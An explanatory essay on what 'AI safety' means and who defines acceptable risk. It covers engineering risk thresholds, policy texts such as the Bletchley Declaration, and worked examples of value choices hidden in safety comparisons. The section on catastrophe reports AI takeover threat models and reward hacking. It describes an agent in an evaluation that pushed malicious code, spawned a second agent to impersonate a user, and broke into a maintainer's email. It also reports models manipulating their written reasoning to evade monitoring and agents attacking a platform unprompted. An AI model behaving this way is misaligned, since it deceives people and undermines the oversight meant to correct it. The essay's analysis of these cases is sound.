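# Critiques of "safer AI" as a policy goal: what counts as safety and who defines it

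## What "safe" means and how safety became a goal of AI policy

For about a decade, governments, technology companies and researchers have said they want artificial intelligence to be safe, or at least safer. "AI safety" is now the name of a research field and appears in the titles of summits, laws and public institutes. The work ranges from testing whether a chatbot would help someone build a weapon to checking whether a hiring program discriminates against women. Hardly anybody argues for unsafe AI, but critics dispute which harms the word "safety" covers and who gets to decide how much harm is acceptable. This section starts with an older meaning of the word, which engineers use for aircraft, power stations and stepladders.

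### Safety in engineering

In everyday speech, something is safe if it will not hurt anybody. Almost nothing meets that standard, so engineers need a weaker definition. The usual reference is William Lowrance's book *Of Acceptable Risk* (1976), which grew out of a study for the US National Academy of Sciences. *On Acceptable Risk*, an EHS Today article by the safety specialists Fred Manuele and Bruce Main, quotes the book's central point: "There are degrees of risk, and consequently there are degrees of safety." On this view, something is safe when people judge its risk of harm acceptable.

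*Safety aspects* (2014), written by the international standards bodies ISO and IEC for people who draft safety standards, defines safety as "freedom from risk which is not tolerable". Risk is the probability of a harm combined with its severity. Harm means injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. Tolerable risk, also called "acceptable risk", is the level of risk that people accept in a given context "based on the current values of society". *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence* (Fearnley and Habli, 2025) describes this as the dominant definition of safety in industry, though safety scientists have others.

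That chain includes two different jobs. The first is to estimate the risk. For a factory press, an engineer can estimate, sometimes poorly, how often hands come near it, how often it closes unexpectedly, whether a worker has time to pull back, and how bad the injury would be. The second job is to decide whether the resulting risk is acceptable, which more measurement cannot settle. Harold Davis made this distinction in *Public safety*, an editorial on Lowrance's book in the magazine of the American Institute of Physics. He wrote that scientists and engineers "can only measure or estimate risk", and that the public or its representatives must then decide whether the thing is safe.

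Mature industries define acceptable risk with numerical thresholds above which somebody has to act. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) gives two examples. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. The British nuclear regulator treats a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant-year as unacceptable, and one below one in a million as broadly acceptable.

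The level of risk people accept differs between settings for reasons that are not technical. Manuele and Main cite a NASA requirement that a spacecraft should lose its crew no more than once in 10,000 missions. They report that a group of safety practitioners overwhelmingly called this risk unacceptable but could not agree to recommend ending space flight. In 1999, the average American had about a 1 in 6,800 chance of dying in a motor vehicle accident, and Americans kept driving. Astronauts volunteer and drivers want to get to work, and both facts affect how much risk people tolerate.

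Defining "safe" as having acceptable risk is awkward because people usually consider the benefits when they accept a risk, and a risk can be worth taking even if the activity isn't safe in the ordinary sense. A climber may find Everest worth the danger and still not call the climb safe. Under this definition, someone who expects enormous benefits from AI can accept a larger risk and still call it "safe".

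ISO/IEC are also wary of the adjective "safe", because readers tend to take it as a promise that nothing can go wrong. They advise drafters of standards to name the objective instead, as in "protective helmet" rather than "safety helmet", or "slip resistant floor-covering" rather than "safe floor-covering". Readers can at least infer that a safety helmet protects the head, but the phrase "safe AI" doesn't specify what AI should be safe from, or for whom.

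"Safer" means an improvement over some baseline, not a particular level of safety. Developers of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, increasingly assess what they call marginal risk, which is the risk a model adds relative to a chosen baseline. Ziosi and colleagues found that developers choose different baselines, including human performance, an earlier state of the world, the company's own previous model, and a competitor's model, so the same model can be safer than its rival but riskier than its predecessor.

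Small increases in risk also add up when the baseline moves. Suppose a company allows each new model to be at most 10% riskier than the last. If ten releases in a row reach that limit, they all pass, but the risk ends up about 2.6 times what it was at the start. The figures are invented, but Ziosi and colleagues warn of this pattern across the whole industry, where competitors measure themselves against one another. European transport regulators also judge new systems by comparison, but they use a shared baseline, requiring each new system to be at least as good overall as the existing state of the art.

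AI has no equivalent of the aviation figure yet. Developers publish safety frameworks, which describe the dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do if they find them. The trigger for action is usually a capability, such as skill at a dangerous task, used in place of an estimate of how likely and how severe the harm would be. Ziosi and colleagues consider such triggers poorly suited to harms that performance tests do not reveal, including violations of fundamental rights.

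### Three uses of "AI safety"

People who work on "AI safety" mean at least three things by it.

The most modest is the prevention of accidents. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, set out a research agenda for machine learning, the branch of AI in which software learns from data or from trial and error. An accident, in their sense, happens when a designer has a task in mind and the system built for it produces harmful and unexpected results. They illustrated five problems with an imaginary office-cleaning robot:

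- It may knock over a vase because that is the quickest way across the room. These are negative side effects.
- If its reward depends on seeing no mess, it may switch off its own vision. This is reward hacking.
- Its owners cannot check every decision, so it has to learn from rare feedback that a stray sweet wrapper is rubbish and a stray phone is not. This is the problem of scalable oversight.
- While trying out new ways to mop, it may put a wet mop into an electrical socket, which makes safe exploration a problem.
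- Habits that work in an office may be dangerous on a factory floor. Researchers call such a change of surroundings distributional shift.

The paper's six researchers thought that talk of superintelligent machines could become needlessly speculative, and they wanted problems that people could experiment on right away. They also limited the paper's scope. Near the end, they list privacy, fairness, security, deliberate abuse and the economic effects of AI as related, urgent problems for other people's research. Some writers would still limit the word "safety" to roughly the paper's own scope. Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, reserve "safety" for unintended harm and "security" for deliberate attack, arguing that the two need different tools. For example, a simple checksum will reveal that noise has garbled a message, but an attacker who alters the message can recompute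 the checksum, and stopping that takes cryptography.

A second group uses "AI safety" to mean preventing catastrophe. The mathematician Norbert Wiener raised this worry as early as 1960, when he wrote that more capable machines might come to dominate people. According to Lin and colleagues, the field that took the name "AI safety" formed from the mid-2000s around hypothetical systems far more capable than humans. Its central problem is alignment, which means making an AI system pursue the goals or values its designers intend. Its main concern is loss of control, in which AI systems act outside human direction and people cannot stop or correct them. Many in this group now also include misuse that could kill large numbers of people, for instance with a biological weapon. This is the narrow conception of AI safety, which covers few kinds of harm, though very large ones.

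In the broad sense, AI safety covers every harm from AI, including discrimination, loss of privacy and economic harm. The White House took something close to this view in its 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which placed safety in its first principle. In *Contesting AI Safety*, Wang (2024) contrasts the Blueprint with SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that the governor vetoed. The Blueprint addressed harms such as discrimination and bias and called for independent audits, while SB 1047 dealt mainly with models that might cause mass casualties or very large financial damage. Wang concludes that a model could satisfy either text and fail the other. Fearnley and Habli also find no consensus on what a safe AI system is, and they call the word's widening meaning "concept creep".

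The broad conception of safety includes much that was already studied in AI ethics, a separate research field concerned with discrimination, privacy, accountability and the distribution of AI's burdens. The field typically examines systems already in use. Wang mentions the automation of social services, which scholars and advocacy groups had criticised for years before chatbots became popular. Such a system may do exactly what the agency that bought it wanted and still treat poor applicants unfairly, which the 2016 definition of an accident doesn't cover. Researchers in AI ethics therefore often prefer a sociotechnical approach, in which they study the technology together with the people, organisations and institutions that build and use it.

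### From a research agenda to a government programme

In 2016, AI safety was mainly a concern of researchers. Wang dates the shift in policy to the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, after which lawmakers wrote about safety increasingly often. The two official texts that did most to establish the word appeared within days of each other in autumn 2023.

President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), on 30 October. The order had eight guiding principles. The first said that AI "must be safe and secure" and named dangers relating to biotechnology, cybersecurity, critical infrastructure and national security. The others covered innovation and competition, workers, civil rights, consumers, privacy, the government's own use of AI, and American leadership abroad. Wang reads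 the order as stretching safety to cover everything from civil rights to biosecurity. That reading fits the title better than the text, which lists civil rights and labour as separate principles from safety. One passage also refers to mistakes that could "jeopardize safety or rights", which suggests that the order treats the two as distinct.

The order's definitions also reflected both broad and narrow conceptions of safety. Its definition of "red-teaming", in which testers attack a system to find its flaws, included searching for harmful or discriminatory outputs. Its definition of a "dual-use foundation model" was much closer to the narrow conception. To qualify, a large general-purpose model had to pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The three examples were help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, powerful cyber attacks, and "the evasion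 of human control or oversight". President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, according to a note to the U.S. Code.

The British government held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union agreed on a joint text, which the UK Government published as *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). The text uses "safe" and "safety" in at least three ways. In the opening lines, "safe" is a general term of approval, and all AI should be safe, "human-centric, trustworthy and responsible". Later, safety appears in a long list of concerns that includes human rights, fairness, accountability, bias and privacy, all of which the signatories called critically important. Another paragraph covers "particular safety risks" at the frontier of AI,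 namely misuse, loss of control, and serious or "even catastrophic" harm. The programme of joint work at the end of the declaration concerns frontier risk.

The summit's papers show the same uncertainty about scope. In its introduction to the event, the UK Government chose misuse and loss of control as the two subjects, adding that this was "not to minimise the wider societal risks" and that other international bodies were already working on those. A discussion paper that the government commissioned for the summit, but did not adopt as policy, listed social harms as one of three groups of danger. Kamala Harris, then the US vice president, objected to the summit's emphasis while it was under way. When an abusive partner threatens a woman with explicit deepfake photographs, she asked, "is that not existential for her?" Afterwards a minister told the UK Parliament that attendees had found misuse,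 loss of control and sudden leaps in capability particularly pressing, and had also discussed disinformation and inequality.

The UK and the United States both announced permanent institutes the same week. The UK Government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* describes the British one as the first state-backed organisation for advanced AI safety, with a mission to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. Japan, Singapore and Canada were among the countries that followed in 2024. The British and American institutes have since dropped "safety" from their names.

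Wang attributes the word's success to safety being a "boundary object", a term that different groups can share without agreeing on its definition. This seems right, and it helps explain how the United States and China could sign the same declaration. The lack of an agreed definition also left the hard choices to whoever later wrote the tests, laws and budgets, and the critics attack those choices.

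Some critics argue that calling AI "safer" presents a value judgement as a technical finding. Others hold that a model's safety also depends on who uses it, where and under what rules. A third objection is that the official idea of safety leaves out harms to some groups of people, and labour advocates make a similar complaint about workers. Some critics also charge that AI companies and a small research community wrote the definition that governments then adopted. On the political right, "safety" has come to suggest censorship and needless regulation. Many people who work on present harms believe that concern about catastrophe draws attention away from those harms.

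## The case for a narrow goal of preventing catastrophe

People can want "AI safety" to mean preventing catastrophe and still think that discrimination and lost privacy are important. Many of them say only that such problems need different experts, different laws and a different name. They argue that some losses can't be repaired, that the law has a gap, that one institute has limited capacity, and that a word covering every value is useless for making decisions. In autumn 2026, several prominent researchers and executives also began to describe the danger as close.

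### What its holders say now

The starkest statement came from Paul Christiano in November 2026 at the Hinton Lectures, a public series that the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton hosts in Toronto. Christiano helped invent the technique that trains chatbots on people's ratings of their answers, later headed safety at the US AI Safety Institute, and joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit in September 2026. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes his opening claim of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years".

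Christiano used "takeover" to mean that AI systems pursuing goals would "call the shots" on Earth, as humans do today. Anyone trying to stop them would be as powerless as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. He thought it reasonably likely that many people would die, and said that even the survivors would have lost their self-determination. If development continues at full speed, he puts the odds over three years at "something like a coin flip". Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* that he also wants developers to stop improving their training algorithms until they can protect the algorithms from theft. Otherwise, a rival could steal them and race ahead just when a company slows down for safety.

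Hinton told the audience that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, is closer than he had believed, and that nobody knows how to control it. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports that he compared the problem to a five-year-old supervising a very tough adult. Christiano gave an example from a safety evaluation by Britain's AI Security Institute, in which an agent running Anthropic's model Claude posted malicious code on GitHub, a site where programmers share their work. When a human maintainer got in the way, the agent set up a second agent, which posed as a user and vouched for the code. The first agent also broke into the maintainer's email.

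In September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), had warned in *An Alien Mind* that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer. OpenAI mainly hopes to monitor models by reading the reasoning they write out as they work. Pachocki reported that this is becoming less reliable, partly because newer models are better at manipulating their own reasoning and partly because they can do more without writing it out. He wants auditors, governments or international bodies to enforce shared "safety bars" that developers must meet before they continue.

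About a week later, Dario Amodei, who co-wrote the 2016 paper on accidents and now runs Anthropic, called for slower progress. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he wrote that he had seen little point in a pause in 2023 because models were then so weak that studying their alignment would have been like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. He changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up its own development, and because in July OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without anyone asking them to. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company with the same access as employees. He also proposed that companies in democracies agree to limit the pace of progress, and that their governments seek a wider agreement with authoritarian states.

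Pachocki and Amodei know these systems well, but their companies also sell them. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Amodei proposed slowing the race when Anthropic was winning it and preparing to sell shares, and asks whether the industry should be allowed to police itself. His question is a good reason to be careful about the remedies these companies propose, but a weaker reason to doubt that the danger is real.

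### Losses that nobody can correct

People can repair most technological failures, at least in part. An agency that wrongly stops someone's benefits can restore them and pay what it owes. After a crash, airlines can ground a type of aircraft while engineers redesign the faulty part. A takeover of the kind Christiano describes would leave nobody able to make such repairs. When he joined OpenAI's board, he warned of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control", as Gibbs (2026) reports in *AI accident is most likely reason you will die*, and said the industry was not on track to reduce this risk to "an acceptable level".

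The size of the damage matters too, because a danger's expected loss is its probability multiplied by that damage. Suppose a government can fund only one of two programmes. The figures are invented and express every kind of damage in money.

- Programme A corrects faulty automated decisions about loans and benefits. It is certain to prevent $20 billion of harm.
- Programme B works on loss of control. A catastrophe would cost $10 trillion, and the programme reduces its probability by a tenth.

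If *p* is the probability of a catastrophe next year without the programme, Programme B prevents an expected loss of 0.1 × *p* × $10 trillion, or *p* × $1 trillion.

| Probability of catastrophe (*p*) | Expected loss that B prevents | Compared with A |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $100 billion | five times as much |
| 2% | $20 billion | the same |
| 1% | $10 billion | half as much |
| 0.1% | $1 billion | a twentieth as much |

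So Programme B is the better choice if *p* is above 2%, and Programme A if it is below. Christiano told Patel in an interview (*Paul Christiano*, 2026) that the risk of a takeover over the next year looked "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk". In this example, those two figures lead to opposite decisions.

The break-even point also depends on the other assumptions. If courts could later repair half the harm from faulty decisions, Programme A would be worth only $10 billion and the break-even point would fall to 1%. If Programme B reduced the probability by a hundredth instead of a tenth, it would rise to 20%. Someone who values humanity's whole future at a thousand times $10 trillion would choose Programme B at any probability above 0.002%. With stakes that high, almost any catastrophe scenario would outweigh almost any ordinary programme, which is a good reason not to decide by multiplication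 alone.

Aviation regulators can check their risk estimates against millions of flights, but estimates of the risk of an AI takeover have no comparable record. *Waiting for the AI Tartars* (2026), an article in the Italian newspaper Il Foglio, objects that an outcome can be grave without having a measured probability. It lists five conditions that an AI system with different goals from ours would have to meet before it could cause human extinction: persistent objectives, money and infrastructure, a way around its controls, coordination among its copies, and dominance over competing people and organisations. If each condition has an even chance of being met, the probability of all five is about 3%, which is just enough to favour Programme B. If each has a one in five chance, the probability is about 0.03%, which is far too low. The multiplication works only if each figure assumes that the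 earlier conditions have been met, and a system that could escape its controls would probably find the remaining ones easier to meet.

The computer scientist Daniel Lemire is more dismissive. In *Fear Is Not an Argument* (2026), he calls the claim that AI might soon kill everyone "vague and unfalsifiable" and brings up the year-2000 computer bug. Christiano's version at least has a definition and a deadline, although no outcome could disprove a forecast of even odds. In *Yes, you should panic about AI* (2026), Bregman defends the people giving the warnings on the grounds that they have been right for ten years, while those who dismissed AI as hype have repeatedly been wrong. The mistakes he describes are mostly about how fast AI would improve. A good record on that question is some reason to listen, but it doesn't show that the same people can forecast a takeover.

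Amodei rejects the idea of a fixed probability. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he says that building AI is not like rolling "a set of grim cosmic dice", because the risk depends on what developers and governments do. He had earlier conceded, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, that there are many ways his concerns could turn out to be moot. His point about choices fits the example, where the government is paying to reduce risk. The starting probability still matters, because it limits how much risk any programme can remove.

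### A gap in the law

A bank whose lending model rejects women more often than equally creditworthy men may be breaking laws decades older than the model. Applicants can complain to a regulator or sue, and a court can order the bank to pay. Loss of control fits existing law much less well. Liability law mostly applies after the damage, and it depends on a defendant who can pay and a court that still functions. Hacking laws generally require a person who meant to break in, and there may be no such person when an AI agent picks its own target.

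Amodei proposes new legislation. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he describes political institutions as slow. His November essay outlines a law with five elements. Developers would have to assess the risks of their models, submit to tests and audits, and admit embedded evaluators. They would also face speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and broader limits on the pace of frontier development. These measures are meant for dangers such as a runaway agent, which a discrimination lawsuit wouldn't stop, and they wouldn't help a rejected loan applicant. A few jurisdictions have recently begun to pass laws for frontier developers, so the legal gap is smaller than it was.

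This argument is weaker if it assumes that existing law covers everything else. Brent Mittelstadt of the Oxford Internet Institute made this criticism in the University of Oxford's *Expert comment* (2023), a collection of reactions to the Bletchley summit. He wrote that researchers had spent a decade developing ways to deal with the risks of existing systems, but governments were still reluctant to regulate.

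### A bounded task for one institute

Reed Albergotti, technology editor of the news site Semafor, argued in *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'* (2024) that the new US AI Safety Institute had too broad a mandate, which ran from nuclear weapons to privacy and workforce skills. He compared AI safety with the work of the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US agency that protects workers from physical harm. No single agency could do that job, he argued, and also prevent workplace discrimination, retrain people who had lost their jobs, make sure that businesses' products were safe and reduce carbon emissions. He also feared that political fights over the ethnic diversity of AI-generated pictures would damage work on biological weapons if the same people were responsible for both.

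In *Six Thoughts on AI Safety*, Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard, restricts his subject to technical means of preventing large-scale harm. He notes that technical means alone can't deal with mass surveillance or AI that strengthens authoritarian governments. Engineers can test whether a model helps a novice make a pathogen, but they have no special competence to decide how much surveillance a country should allow.

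Albergotti's comparison with OSHA supports giving an AI institute a bounded task, but it doesn't show that the task should be preventing catastrophe. OSHA can leave discrimination, consumer products and pollution alone because other US agencies handle them. A narrow AI institute would be easier to defend if agencies with similar money and powers handled the harms it left out. OSHA's remit also depends on the kind of harm, not its size, so its inspectors deal with falls from ladders as well as explosions.

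Alondra Nelson, who led work on the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, also disputed the history. She told Albergotti that academics and companies' trust and safety teams had used a broad definition of safety from the start, and that the British institute had tried to narrow it.

### A word that covers every value

John Tasioulas, a legal philosopher at Oxford, thought the Bletchley Declaration had stretched "safety" to include human rights and the UN's development goals. In his comment for the University of Oxford, he described the result as "pretty much all values under the sun."

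Such a broad meaning causes trouble when two of those values conflict. Suppose a developer can make its model refuse more questions about viruses. The stricter version gives would-be attackers less help, but it also turns away more students and wrongly refuses people who write imperfect English more often than other users. If safety includes both security and fairness, a developer told to release "the safer model" won't know which version to choose. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned of extinction from AI for more than a decade, told Albergotti that keeping AI from killing everyone and getting banks' AI to make fair loans should have different names. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risks, suggested naming the concern, so that people worried about deepfakes talk about deepfakes.

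Tasioulas did not share their conclusion. He hoped the wide wording meant that governments had recognised the focus on existential risk as too restrictive. Mittelstadt, writing in the same collection, complained that the summit had defined safety too narrowly. In *Comment on the Bletchley Declaration* (2023), Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who directs a research programme on AI at Cambridge, welcomed the text as an international consensus that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm. Officials could get little guidance from the word "safety" if three specialists understood the summit's use of it so differently.

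Broad words can still be useful. "Health" covers everything from acne to plague, yet health ministries make decisions because they have budgets, priorities and separate departments. A broad safety institute could do the same, and Aguirre's advice to name the particular concern would help it too.

### Where catastrophe begins

"Catastrophe" is also vague until somebody chooses a cut-off. Christiano means the end of human control over the planet. Amodei's example of "catastrophic damage" is a swarm of agents that takes over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He thinks this could cost hundreds of billions of dollars, with greater damage later as AI becomes more powerful.

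A loss of that size would be terrible, but countries can recover from it. If the catastrophe in the earlier example cost $300 billion instead of $10 trillion, the probability would have to be above 67% for Programme B to be the better choice. The argument from irreversibility is therefore strong for takeover and extinction but much weaker for large accidents that people can repair, which the narrow conception often also includes.

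Laws and company frameworks usually set the cut-off for catastrophe in deaths or dollars, and some harms will always fall just below it. Suppose a rule counts only single events that kill at least 100 people. A faulty program for prioritising hospital patients that causes two deaths a month in each of 50 hospitals would kill 1,200 people a year without meeting the definition. People have to choose both the number and the restriction to single events, because testing a model can't determine either.

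Slow harms can also become as large as sudden ones. A harm that costs $50 billion in its first year and grows by 20% a year adds up to about $9.3 trillion over 20 years, nearly as much as the original $10 trillion catastrophe. Albergotti later warned in *We have nothing to fear but AI fear itself* (2026) that blind belief in predictions of extinction could hide economic or social destabilisation. Some people who warn of loss of control share these worries. Amodei lists serious economic disruption among the main risks of AI, and Pachocki wants to prevent extreme concentration of power among the few people who operate the largest computers.

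Defenders of the narrow goal can reply that slow harms leave time to notice and correct them. This is often true if somebody measures the harm and those affected have enough power to demand a change. A gradual concentration of power could leave them unable to demand one, and it might be as hard to reverse as a takeover even though no single event crossed the cut-off.

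## The objection that "safer" hides value judgements

People who set a threshold for catastrophe have to choose a number of deaths or dollars, and testing a model can't determine that number. Many critics think safety claims in general depend on similar choices. When a company announces that its new model is safer than the old one, the claim sounds like a measurement, and it is usually based on one. But someone first had to decide what to measure, and then whether the result was good enough. The announcement rarely mentions either decision.

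### Five choices and two systems

Anyone who claims that one AI system is safer than another has made at least five choices:

- They chose which harms count. A chatbot's developer might count instructions for making explosives but not bad advice about a divorce.
- They chose whose harms count, perhaps only those of the system's users, or also those of people its decisions affect.
- They chose a comparison, such as last year's model, a rival product, a human professional or no system at all.
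- They chose how much harm is acceptable.
- They chose how to measure the harm, for instance from hospital records, complaints or scores on a test.

Suppose a health service uses a program to set the dose of a blood-thinning drug for each of a million patients. Too high a dose causes dangerous bleeding. The current program, System A, seriously injures 100 patients a year, spread evenly across all patients. A new program, System B, would seriously injure only 80, but 60 of them would be among the 50,000 patients with weak kidneys, whose bodies clear the drug slowly. All the figures are invented.

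| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Serious injuries a year | 100 | 80 |
| Injuries among the 50,000 with weak kidneys | 5 | 60 |
| Injuries among the other 950,000 | 95 | 20 |
| Rate per 10,000 with weak kidneys | 1 | 12 |
| Rate per 10,000 among the others | 1 | 0.2 |

The company selling System B can truthfully advertise 20% fewer serious injuries, but a patient with weak kidneys can correctly object that her own risk has risen twelvefold. They agree on every number in the table but disagree about whose injuries should determine whether System B counts as safer.

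Setting a regulatory limit also involves a value judgement, because somebody has to choose what the limit applies to. If the health service allows at most 90 injuries a year in total, only System B passes. The result is reversed if it allows at most 5 injuries per 10,000 in any group of patients. Giving only a little more weight to kidney patients is also enough to favour System A. Someone who thinks an injury to a kidney patient is 1.4 times as bad as an injury to anyone else, perhaps because kidney patients recover more slowly, should prefer it.

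How the health service counts injuries can bias the result further. If patients with weak kidneys report only half of their injuries, the service will record about 98 injuries under System A and 50 under System B, so System B will appear to have cut injuries nearly in half.

A better option would be for the health service to use System A for patients with weak kidneys and System B for everyone else, which would bring injuries down to 25. Doctors could only think of this if somebody had broken the totals down by kidney function.

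### Driverless cars against human drivers

Real comparisons are messier than this. One of the best available for any AI system comes from Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in American cities. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (Fortune, 2026) reports the company's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026. Waymo found that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have been.

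The word "comparable" refers to a baseline that somebody had to construct. For a paper on Waymo's first 56.7 million miles, the company's researchers Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) started from police records of crashes involving human-driven passenger vehicles in the areas where Waymo operates. They adjusted for where in each city Waymo's cars drive and added an estimate of unreported injury crashes. They counted every injury crash, whoever was to blame.

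This baseline includes drunk drivers, exhausted drivers and people looking at their phones. It's a sensible choice for a city that wants to know what happens when robotaxis replace ordinary driving. A passenger deciding between a robotaxi and a lift from a careful, sober friend needs a different baseline. If careful drivers had half as many injury crashes as average drivers, the reduction compared with them would be 64% instead of 82%.

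Whether to count all miles or only those with passengers is also a choice. Waymo's total includes the miles its robotaxis drive empty between rides. If those made up 40% of the total, its cars would have 30 injury crashes, not 18, over enough passenger miles for average human drivers to have 100. With both of these invented adjustments, the reduction would shrink to 40%, which is still large. The choice of baseline therefore changes the size of Waymo's advantage here without removing it. Cheap rides might also lead people to travel more, but total travel would have to grow more than fivefold to cancel an 82% reduction.

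The figure is less informative about deaths, because an injury crash may involve anything from a sprained wrist to a fatality. The American average is about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, so average driving would have produced roughly three deaths over Waymo's 270 million miles. With numbers that small, the result of a comparison would depend mostly on chance. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in the RAND report *Driving to Safety*, calculated that driverless cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that they were no deadlier than human drivers.

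The figure also leaves out incidents that injure nobody, even when they alarm a regulator. On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo's cars from freeways after several drove into a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said there were no collisions or injuries.

An average could also hide a group that fares worse, as in the drug example. Kusano and colleagues checked for some of these differences by separating crashes by type, and found 92% fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians. So at least Waymo's cars weren't making passengers safer at the expense of pedestrians.

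### Starr on individual and societal risk

Engineers were arguing about these choices long before anyone applied them to AI. Chauncey Starr, an American nuclear engineer who helped found the quantitative study of technological risk, was a central figure. Khlaaf and West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, a paper on military AI, revive his distinction between an individual and a societal way of valuing harm. Someone who only adds up days would consider one person being disabled for a year as bad as 365 people each being disabled for a day. On the individual valuation, the year of disability is worse because each further day harms the same person more than the last.

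Starr and his colleague Chris Whipple extended the idea to the danger of death in a 1980 article that Kunreuther (1982) reprinted in *Risk*. They argued that society may reasonably treat the harm from a risk as proportional to its size, since doubling the chance of death doubles the expected number of deaths. For the person in danger, the harm rises faster than the risk and becomes infinite as death approaches certainty. Most people will accept a tiny chance of dying to get to work, but hardly anyone would accept certain death for a thousand times as much convenience.

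A planner who compares the two drug programs by adding up injuries prefers System B. A second planner squares each patient's probability of injury before adding, so that twice the danger counts four times as much. System A then scores 1,000,000 × (1/10,000)², which is 0.01. System B scores about 0.072, almost all of it from the patients with weak kidneys, so the second planner considers it about seven times as bad. Any other rule that gives enough extra weight to concentrated danger will also reverse the first planner's decision.

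Experts have also disagreed about how to weigh one large accident against many small ones. Starr and Whipple mention the economist Richard Zeckhauser, who argued that an accident killing many people at once harms society less per death than scattered accidents do, because fewer survivors are left to mourn. They also quote a writer named Wilson, who pointed out that small accidents killed about 2 million people a year worldwide, or 4 billion in 2,000 years, and society carried on. A single accident that killed 4 billion people, then about the whole population of the world, would end society. People who want AI safety to concentrate on catastrophe are using Wilson's argument, but someone could accept every probability they give and still weigh the deaths as Zeckhauser did.

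Starr thought that experts should not settle such questions. According to Khlaaf and West, he held that technologists in a democracy should only measure the risk, and that a society which lets them make the decision is showing signs of autocracy. They also report his view that autocracies and armed forces lean towards the societal valuation, while democracies mix the two. That contrast is too simple, since democratic health services routinely add up benefits across patients when they decide which drugs to buy.

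Starr and Whipple wrote that governments work through agencies and committees, so in practice a few people in those bodies make the choice. In the same collection, the nuclear physicist Alvin Weinberg called setting a standard "intrinsically a political act" even when the risk is well known. His example was the American speed limit of 55 miles per hour, which people believed was saving several thousand lives a year. A lower limit would have saved more, but politicians settled on 55 without deriving it from a calculation.

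### Starr's thresholds

Starr (1981), in *Risk Criteria for Nuclear Power Plants*, suggested an upper bound on the risk from a plant of about 10⁻⁴ deaths per person per year, or 100 deaths a year per million people. Designers would aim for a much lower target of 10⁻⁸, which he also expressed as 0.1 deaths a year per million. Khlaaf and West quote both versions of the target, but the two don't match, because 10⁻⁸ equals 0.01 deaths a year per million.

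Khlaaf and West copied the mistake from the abstract of Starr's paper. The intended target was probably 10⁻⁸. Starr described it as about a hundredth of the minimal risk from natural hazards, which gives 10⁻⁸ if that risk is one in a million a year. Solomon and Nelson's 1982 RAND Corporation study for the Oak Ridge National Laboratory, *An Evaluation of Alternative Safety Criteria for Nuclear Power Plants*, also records his goal as 10⁻⁸.

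Even in the correct figures, the upper bound is 10,000 times the target, and Solomon and Nelson worried that so wide a gap might cancel the benefit of having a number. They compared about 90 proposed safety criteria for nuclear power. The highest acceptable frequency of a reactor core melt ranged from one in 2 million per reactor-year to about one in 220, a 9,000-fold difference. One proposal based its limit for nearby residents on 1% of the yearly death risk of a ten-year-old white girl, the lowest of any demographic group. Another used the natural variation in background radiation across the country.

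Each starting point has some merit, and Solomon and Nelson found that equally plausible arguments often led to very different limits. They based their own range on a combination of the criteria they liked best, and called that basis "simple and highly subjective". Nuclear engineers' experience suggests that AI policymakers who asked experts for a limit of this kind would get dozens of different ones.

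### Whether to speak of risk at all

All these proposals aim to limit death or injury, but many people judge technology by more than that. Harry Otway and Detlof von Winterfeldt, also in Kunreuther's collection, describe an experiment in which experts and members of the public rated the riskiness of 30 technologies and activities. The experts' ratings closely followed the number of deaths each one caused. The public rated nuclear power the riskiest, even though they estimated that it caused the fewest deaths in an average year, so they were evidently worried about something else. Other studies found that people dislike risks they haven't chosen, can't control or don't understand, and that opponents of nuclear power also worried about dependence on experts and the power of big business.

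Another contributor to the collection, J. Conrad, thought that arguments about nuclear risk often concealed "other, more central dimensions of the conflict". People who objected to the power of the nuclear industry had to argue about accident probabilities, where the industry's experts had the advantage.

The political theorist Langdon Winner argued in *The Whale and the Reactor* that critics of a technology can lose the debate by agreeing to call their subject "risk". Parents would call a deep pit beside the path to school a hazard and demand that somebody fill it in. But people usually speak of taking a risk when they hope to gain something, as gamblers and investors do. Someone who calls a polluting factory a risk has therefore accepted that its benefits belong in the calculation, and perhaps that she receives some of them.

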